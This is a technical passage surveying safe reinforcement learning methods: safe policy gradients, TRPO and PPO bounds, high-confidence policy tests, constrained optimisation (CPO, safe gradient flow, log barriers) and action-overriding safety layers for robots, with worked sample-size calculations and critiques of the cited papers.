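Strict improvement is often more than an engineer needs. Someone who replaces a working controller with a learning one may only care that the new one never does much worse than the old. Papini and colleagues adapt SPG to such requirements by allowing update k to lower J by at most Δₖ. With the step size 1/L, the gain is at least (‖ĝ‖/L)(‖ĝ‖/2 − e), so the learner can stop sampling as soon as

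e ≤ ‖ĝ‖/2 + LΔₖ/‖ĝ‖

In the worked task, again without the correction for repeated checks, even a small allowance saves most of the trials:

| Allowed loss in one update | Trajectories if ‖ĝ‖ = 1 | Most that any update can need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 million | no limit |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 246,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,340 | 24,600 |

The last column exists because the right-hand side of the stopping rule is never below √(2LΔₖ), whatever the length of ĝ. A short gradient produces a short step, so even a step in the wrong direction stays within the allowance. This probably explains why the batch size on the cart-pole levelled off instead of growing indefinitely.

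A hundred updates that each lose 0.1 would lose 10 in total, so the loss allowed at each update has to depend on the learner's performance so far. The baseline constraint requires every policy to reach at least a fraction λ of a trusted controller's performance J_b. The allowed loss is then J(θₖ) − λJ_b, or zero if that is negative. The milestone constraint replaces J_b with the best performance so far, and with λ = 1 it again requires monotonic improvement.

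If J_b = 10, λ = 0.9 and the learner has reached a performance of 20, the baseline constraint would let the next update lower performance by up to 11, and the milestone constraint by up to 2. The learner has to estimate its current performance from trials, so the algorithm uses a cautious estimate and reserves part of the failure probability for errors in that estimate.

Both constraints assume positive returns. If J_b is −10, then 0.9 times J_b is −9, which is a higher return than the trusted controller's. For tasks with negative returns, the designer would have to state the allowed loss as an amount rather than as a fraction of J_b.

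The cart-pole experiment used the milestone constraint with λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the paper's formula, λ = 0.1 would protect only a tenth of the best performance so far, but according to the text it protects 90 per cent. The experiment's λ may instead be the fraction the learner is allowed to lose, so it is hard to tell how strict the tested limits were.

### Linear systems without a reward ceiling

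SPG doesn't cover the cart from the earlier examples, because the cart's reward has no ceiling R. In linear systems with quadratic cost, the safe step size can depend on the current controller's cost instead of R. Earlier work computed one fixed step size from the starting controller's cost. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) recomputes the step size at every update.

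The cost never rises under this rule, so the permitted step never gets shorter. The guaranteed fraction of the remaining excess cost that each update removes is at least as large as with the fixed step. SPG instead keeps the step constant and increases the batch size.

If the cost covers an endless trial, a guarantee that it never rises also ensures that every controller during learning is stable, because an unstable one would have infinite cost. However, the formula for the rate of progress has no term for sampling error, and a learner without a model also has to estimate the current cost from trials.

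### TRPO and PPO

TRPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a bound in the style of Kakade and Langford. It measures the difference between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they give every action the same probability. Papini and colleagues write the bound as

J(new) − J(old) ≥ predicted gain − 2γR/(1 − γ)³ · (largest KL divergence in any state)

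Unlike SPG's bound, this bound applies to any two policies with random actions, including neural networks. But the learner can't compute the predicted gain or the penalty exactly, because the gain depends on true advantages and the penalty depends on the worst state, which the machine may never have visited. TRPO estimates the gain from the batch and replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence between the policies over sampled states.

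The limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used is far too loose for the original bound to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a largest divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 18, while J lies between −10 and 10. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 19,800, while J lies between −100 and 100.

PPO drops the explicit limit and clips the probability ratios, usually at 20 per cent above or below 1. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further but doesn't prevent an update from doing so. Both methods usually keep successive policies close together, which makes large, sudden drops in performance less likely. Neither gives engineers a usable limit on the chance that an update makes the policy worse.

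According to Papini and colleagues, later work removed only some of TRPO's approximations. They avoid the approximations in their own guarantee by giving up most of what makes TRPO and PPO useful. The guarantee provides no constants for neural networks, and it excludes critics, whose bias the error bound doesn't cover.

### Testing a policy before using it

A learner can also leave the update rule alone and test its result. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh took this approach in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015):

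1. Split the trajectories from earlier policies into two sets.
2. Use one set to find a promising new policy, by any method.
3. Use the other set and importance sampling to compute a lower confidence limit on the new policy's performance.
4. Run the new policy only if that limit is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise keep the old one.

The separate test set matters because the search favours policies that happen to look good on the data it uses. The test needs no smoothness constant and works for a neural network as well as a single gain, because importance sampling uses only the action probabilities. It can also reject an update that went wrong for reasons other than gradient noise, such as a biased critic or a badly tuned optimiser.

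The test's weakness is the variance of the importance weights. In the earlier example, with trials of 100 steps, 1,000 old trajectories were only as informative as 18 fresh ones, though in ten-step trials they would be as informative as about 670. The test is therefore practical for short trials and small changes, but in long trials it will usually reject even a good policy.

A confidence limit that is valid for any distribution must allow for the largest possible weighted return, which can be very large. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried limits based on Student's t-test and on resampling the data. These need far fewer trials, but their error rates are only approximately correct, and rare large weights can make these limits unreliable. Testing many candidates on the same held-out trials also raises the chance that a bad one passes, unless the designer makes each test stricter.

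### Penalties for danger raise the price

All these guarantees concern average return, so they protect a machine only as far as the reward penalises damage. In the earlier example, where the chance of a fall rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the penalty for a fall must exceed about 111 to outweigh a gain of 1 per trial (ignoring discounting). With a penalty that large, SPG needs much more data to maintain its guarantee.

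If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the designer sets the penalty at 111, then R rises from 1 to 111. Because ε(δ) and L are both proportional to R, each update with the same ‖ĝ‖ then needs about 12,000 times as many trajectories and takes a step 111 times shorter. In the worked task, a gradient of length 10 would need 484 million trajectories instead of 39,300. The penalty may also lengthen the gradient, which would partly offset these effects, but falls are rare and add to the gradient only in proportion to how often they happen.

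## Can explicit safety limits hold while gradients are noisy?

Putting a large penalty for damage into the reward makes guarantees of monotonic improvement far more expensive. The designer can instead measure danger with its own signal. At each step the machine then returns a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, which might be 1 outside a safe region and 0 inside it. The learning problem becomes

maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0

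where C(θ) is the expected discounted sum of the costs along one trajectory, minus the limit that the designer allows. This is constrained reinforcement learning. A policy counts as safe if C(θ) ≤ 0, and its margin is −C(θ), the distance still left to the limit. The limit applies to every policy that runs during learning.

### Noise in the value and in the slope

Let Δ be the change an update makes to the parameters, and let L be the smoothness constant of C. Then

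C(θ + Δ) ≤ C(θ) + ∇C(θ)·Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖²

The learner has to estimate both C(θ) and ∇C(θ) from trials. Shortening the update proportionally reduces the effect of an error in ∇C(θ), but does not reduce the effect of an error in C(θ).

Suppose that in the one-step example (σ = 0.1) any action above some level damages the machine, and the designer allows damage in at most 1 per cent of trials. The current rate is 0.8 per cent, so the margin is 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002. With 1,000 trials, the typical error in the estimated rate is 0.0028, which is larger than the margin. The slope of the damage rate is 0.22, with a typical error of 0.08, but this adds an error of only 0.0004 over an update of length 0.005. Reducing the error in the rate to half the margin takes about 7,900 trials, or 22 hours at ten seconds each.

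The errors in the estimated damage rate and its estimated slope also tend to be in the same direction, because both estimates come from the same trials. In a batch of 100 trials, there is a 45 per cent chance of no damage. Both estimates are then zero, so the limit has no effect on the update.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues extended TRPO to this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Each update of their algorithm, CPO, maximises the predicted gain in reward while keeping the predicted cost below the limit and the KL divergence from the old policy within a set maximum.

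Even if every quantity is known exactly, the new policy may exceed the limit by up to √(2D)·γA/(1 − γ)², where D is the permitted divergence and A is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,400 times A.

The practical version of constrained policy optimization (CPO) uses linear approximations of the gain and the cost, then shortens the step if the batch suggests the step would break the limit. If no permitted step exists, it takes one aimed only at lowering the cost. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, point out that CPO's safety guarantee relies on exact gradients, which a learner without a model doesn't have.

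### The safe gradient flow

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include the sampling error in their guarantee. They start from the safe gradient flow, a rule for moving θ continuously through time. At each moment θ moves in the direction ξ that is closest to ∇J among those satisfying

∇C·ξ ≤ −vC

The left-hand side is the rate at which C changes, and v is a positive constant. With v = 1 and C = −0.5, the cost can rise at a rate of at most 0.5. At the limit the cost cannot rise, so a flow that starts on the safe side never crosses it.

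A learner can only move in separate steps, so the algorithm solves a small problem at each update:

maximise ∇J·Δ − ‖Δ‖²/(2α)

subject to vαC + ∇C·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2α) ≤ 0

Without the constraint, the solution is the ordinary policy-gradient step α∇J. The squared term in the constraint covers the curvature of C. If α is at most 1/L, combining the constraint with the smoothness inequality gives C(θ + Δ) ≤ (1 − vα)C(θ). The margin therefore shrinks by at most a fraction vα per update. (The paper defines L as a limit on how fast C itself changes, but this argument needs a limit on how fast its gradient changes, which is the definition in the authors' later paper.)

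The permitted updates form a ball centred on −α∇C, and the solution is the point of the ball nearest to α∇J. It has a closed form:

Δ = α(∇J − u∇C)/(1 + u)

The weight u is zero when the ordinary step is permitted and grows when reward and safety conflict. With one parameter and ∇J = ∇C = 1, every gain in reward also raises the cost. If v = 1 and α = 0.1, the ordinary step is 0.1. The algorithm takes the full step when the margin is 1.5, but shortens it to 0.041 when the margin is 0.5 and to 0.001 when the margin is 0.01.

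### How many trajectories a safe update needs

The algorithm replaces C, ∇C and ∇J with estimates from N trajectories of the current policy. The estimate of C is the average discounted cost, and the gradients come from GPOMDP with an optional baseline. With a corrected factor of 2 from the later paper, the tail bounds are

P( |Ĉ − C| > e ) ≤ 2·exp( −Ne²/(2B²) )

P( ‖ĝ_C − ∇C‖ > e ) ≤ 2d·exp( −Ne²/(2dG²) )

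where ĝ_C is the estimate of ∇C, d is the number of parameters, B is the largest possible discounted cost of a trajectory and G is the largest possible component of a one-trajectory gradient estimate. Both bounds are exponential, like those behind Safe Policy Gradient (SPG).

To see how much error an update can tolerate, Mestres and colleagues calculate

M = [ (1 − vα)|Ĉ| + ½(1/α − L)‖Δ‖² ] / (1 + ‖Δ‖)

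The numerator is the room left below the limit according to the estimates. If neither estimate is off by more than M, the next policy is safe. Setting e = M in the tail bounds gives the required number of trajectories, the larger of

2B²·log(2/δ)/M² and 2dG²·log(2d/δ)/M²

The next policy then satisfies the limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the estimated cost is slightly above the limit, a similar condition ensures a return to safety. Over H updates, the failure probabilities total at most 2Hδ, so keeping the total at 5 per cent over 1,500 updates requires δ = 0.000017. Because δ is inside a logarithm, this smaller value requires only about three times as many trajectories as δ = 0.05.

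M depends on the estimates, so the learner can check the condition only after running a batch. If the condition fails, Mestres and colleagues recommend running more trajectories. Their guarantee does not account for the repeated checks this leads to, whereas SPG divides its failure probability among its checks.

### Results in simulation

In the main test, a simulated point robot had to reach a target among five obstacles. Its policy had 800 parameters, and each of the 1,500 updates used 100 trajectories. In a harder version, a wheeled robot started from a random policy that was usually unsafe, and each of the 4,000 updates used 200 trajectories.

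Mestres and colleagues compared their algorithm with CPO and with a primal-dual method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight when the policy breaks the limit. If the weight starts too low, the policy has to break the limit before the weight rises. The table shows average returns over the last 100 updates and the share of policies with an estimated cost within the limit, across five runs:

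| Method | Point robot: return | Safe policies | Wheeled robot: return | Safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, starting weight 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, starting weight 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| Safe gradient flow | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

The primal-dual method is clearly worse at staying safe. CPO and the safe gradient flow differ only slightly in safety, with about 9 and 3 unsafe policies out of 7,500 for the point robot, and these counts rely on noisy estimates of the cost. The difference in return on the wheeled robot is more convincing.

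With 10 trajectories per update, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the policies were unsafe, and with 400 none were. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their theoretical batch sizes may be conservative, and the point-robot results support this. The largest possible margin in that task is about 0.32. For a short update with δ = 0.05, the value estimate alone would need at least 289,000 trajectories, and the gradient bound would need about 30 trillion.

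That number is partly due to the proof requiring the same accuracy M for the value and the gradient, even though the gradient error has almost no effect when the step is short. If the proof split the available margin equally between the two errors, an update of length 0.01 would need about 12 billion trajectories.

The experiment also used a step size α of 0.5, which is larger than the theory allows. The authors' later formula gives an L of at least 100,000 here, which would limit α to 0.00001. So the experiment shows that the update rule works well in this task, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

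### An average limit and a limit on every trajectory

A limit on expected cost permits individual accidents. If one trial in a hundred may leave the safe region, a learner that runs 150,000 trials (100 for each of 1,500 updates) can leave it 1,500 times without breaking the limit. An average also doesn't show how severe accidents are, since one accident of cost 100 in a hundred trials gives the same average as a cost of 1 in every trial.

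In the point-robot task, the cost is 0.99 at each step outside the safe region and slightly negative inside it. Without discounting, meeting the limit guarantees only that about half of a policy's trajectories avoid collisions. The designers chose a looser cost for the wheeled robot, and the same formula gives no guarantee there. The learned policies may well collide much less often than the constraint allows.

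The designer can choose a cost that controls whole trajectories, as Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, explain. Suppose the cost is 1 at each step outside the region, and the limit on its expected discounted sum is pγᵀ. Even an exit at the last step adds at least γᵀ to the sum, so the probability of any exit is at most p. (The paper's formula has a plus sign where the limit should be subtracted, which would make the constraint impossible to satisfy.)

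A chance constraint keeps the probability that a trajectory is unsafe at or below a limit p, which can't be zero for a Gaussian policy because the policy can always draw an extreme action. A small p is also hard to verify. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 trial in 10,000 leaves the safe region takes about 30,000 trials without an exit, or 83 hours at ten seconds each.

### Reusing old trajectories

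The off-policy version from October 2025 can use trajectories from earlier policies or from an existing data set, and it can handle several constraints. With q constraints and H updates, the policy stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the estimation errors go to zero, and the constraints meet certain conditions, the policy converges to a point where no small permitted change improves the reward.

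Importance sampling saves trials but adds variance, because the importance ratios multiply over the whole trajectory. Mestres and colleagues assume a minimum probability for every action. If this minimum is 0.1, the weight of a 51-step trajectory can reach 10⁵¹, and the general variance bound contains the square of that number.

They also give a tighter bound for policies that are close together. Let x be the largest change in any action's log-probability between the two policies. The bound for an old 51-step trajectory is e¹⁰²ˣ times the bound for a fresh one. If half the trajectories are old, reuse lowers the overall bound only if this factor is below 3. That requires x to be below about 0.011, so no action's probability can change by more than about 1 per cent.

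Unrestricted reuse of old trajectories also gained little in the simulations. In a navigation task, the off-policy version used 100 new trajectories and 100 from the previous policy for each update. With no limit on the weights, it performed about as well as the on-policy version. When Mestres and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, the off-policy version learned in significantly fewer updates than it did without clipping, and in significantly fewer than the on-policy version.

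On a simulated cart-pole with a wall to avoid, the learner collected 30 trajectories at a time, split them into two sets of 15 and made an update with each. Over 300 rounds it collected 9,000 trajectories, which would take 25 hours at ten seconds each. CPO and all versions of the new algorithm kept the average cost within the limit, and the clipped version performed best. But clipping biases the estimates, and the safety theorem assumes unbiased ones, so its guarantee doesn't cover the clipped version.

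### Log barriers

A log-barrier method adds a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity at the limit:

J(θ) + η·log(−C(θ))

The gradient of this objective is ∇J − η∇C/(−C), so the push away from the limit grows as the margin −C shrinks. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) shows how noise affects this gradient. The estimate divides one noisy quantity by another, so it is biased even if both are unbiased, and it can be heavy-tailed. In the one-step example with 1,000 trials and a true margin of 0.002, the estimated margin would be negative in 18 per cent of batches and exactly zero in another 10 per cent.

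The algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the margin and limits the length of the step to

margin / ( 2·slope + √(L·margin) )

where the slope is a cautious upper estimate of how steeply the cost changes along the step. This rule ensures that no update uses up more than half of the margin. Near the limit, halving the margin roughly halves the permitted step.

Ni and Kamgarpour apply the algorithm to policy gradients with GPOMDP estimates. For a given accuracy and η, the required number of trajectories grows as the fourth power of 1/margin, so halving the margin requires 16 times as many. They prove that with high probability the margin never falls below a fixed multiple of η, which keeps the number of trajectories bounded. They assume that the starting policy is safe and that, close to the limit, some direction leads away from it. The required batches are still very large.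 With one constraint, the bound on batch size grows as (1 − γ)⁻¹⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10¹⁴.

The method needs about ε⁻⁶ samples to come within ε of the best performance, apart from an error due to the form of the policy. A comparable method that limits only the average violation over the whole run needs about ε⁻⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by about 64 for the first method and 16 for the second. But limiting only the average lets very cautious policies offset dangerous ones, even if a dangerous one has already broken the machine.

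Ni and Kamgarpour tested the log-barrier method on a small grid world. Two competing algorithms also stayed safe, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand, and on hardware that tuning could involve unsafe runs. The log-barrier method set its step size from the samples, though it needed more samples near the safety limit.

### Overriding dangerous actions

These methods all protect the machine by controlling how the policy changes. A protective layer instead checks each action before it reaches the motors. It lets safe actions through and replaces dangerous ones, usually with the nearest action it predicts to be safe. A bad gradient estimate can still ruin the policy's performance, but the layer can keep every trajectory inside the safe region if its predictions are right.

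One common safety layer uses a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe region. The layer lets this function fall at most at a rate proportional to its current value. The safe gradient flow applies the same rule to parameters instead of states.

The safety layer requires information about how actions change the state, how large disturbances can be, and from which states the machine can still avoid danger. A cart moving at 2 metres per second with a maximum braking of 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so a layer that checks only one short step ahead would brake too late. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues need less prior knowledge because they learn a linear model of how each action changes the safety signal. The layer is then only as reliable as that model, and someone has to collect the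 model's training data before the layer exists.

A safety layer that overrides actions doesn't bias the gradient estimate if the learner computes the score from the action the policy proposed. The layer then counts as part of the system, and the estimate is correct for the policy and layer together. If the learner instead applies the original policy's score formula to the executed action, the likelihood-ratio identity no longer holds.

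In the one-step example, suppose the layer caps every action at θ, so it overrides half of them. The true gradient falls from 1 to 0.5. The mean estimate is also 0.5 if the scores are computed from the proposed actions. If they are computed from the executed actions, the mean estimate is −39.4, which has the wrong sign, and running more trials would not correct it.

Learning can still stall when the scores are correct. If the policy's mean action is three standard deviations above the cap, the safety layer changes almost every proposed action to the same one. The true gradient is then only 0.001, while the noise without a baseline is about as large as before. The layer can also hide the fact that the policy would be dangerous without it.

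Another option is to give dangerous actions zero probability in the policy. The learner can then use the ordinary score of this restricted policy. However, Mestres and colleagues note that the restriction can exclude better policies, and that nobody has formally quantified the resulting loss in performance.

Hardware experiments support controlling actions more strongly than constraining updates. Mestres and colleagues leave physical tests of their algorithm to future work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2025), Liu and colleagues construct an action space in which every action respects the constraints, and demonstrate it on a real robot playing air hockey. Their method requires known constraint functions and a model of how the robot moves.

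A person can also take the layer's place, as in the robot-arm experiments of Luo, Xu and colleagues. Their method doesn't use likelihood-ratio scores, so it can learn directly from the actions the person chose.
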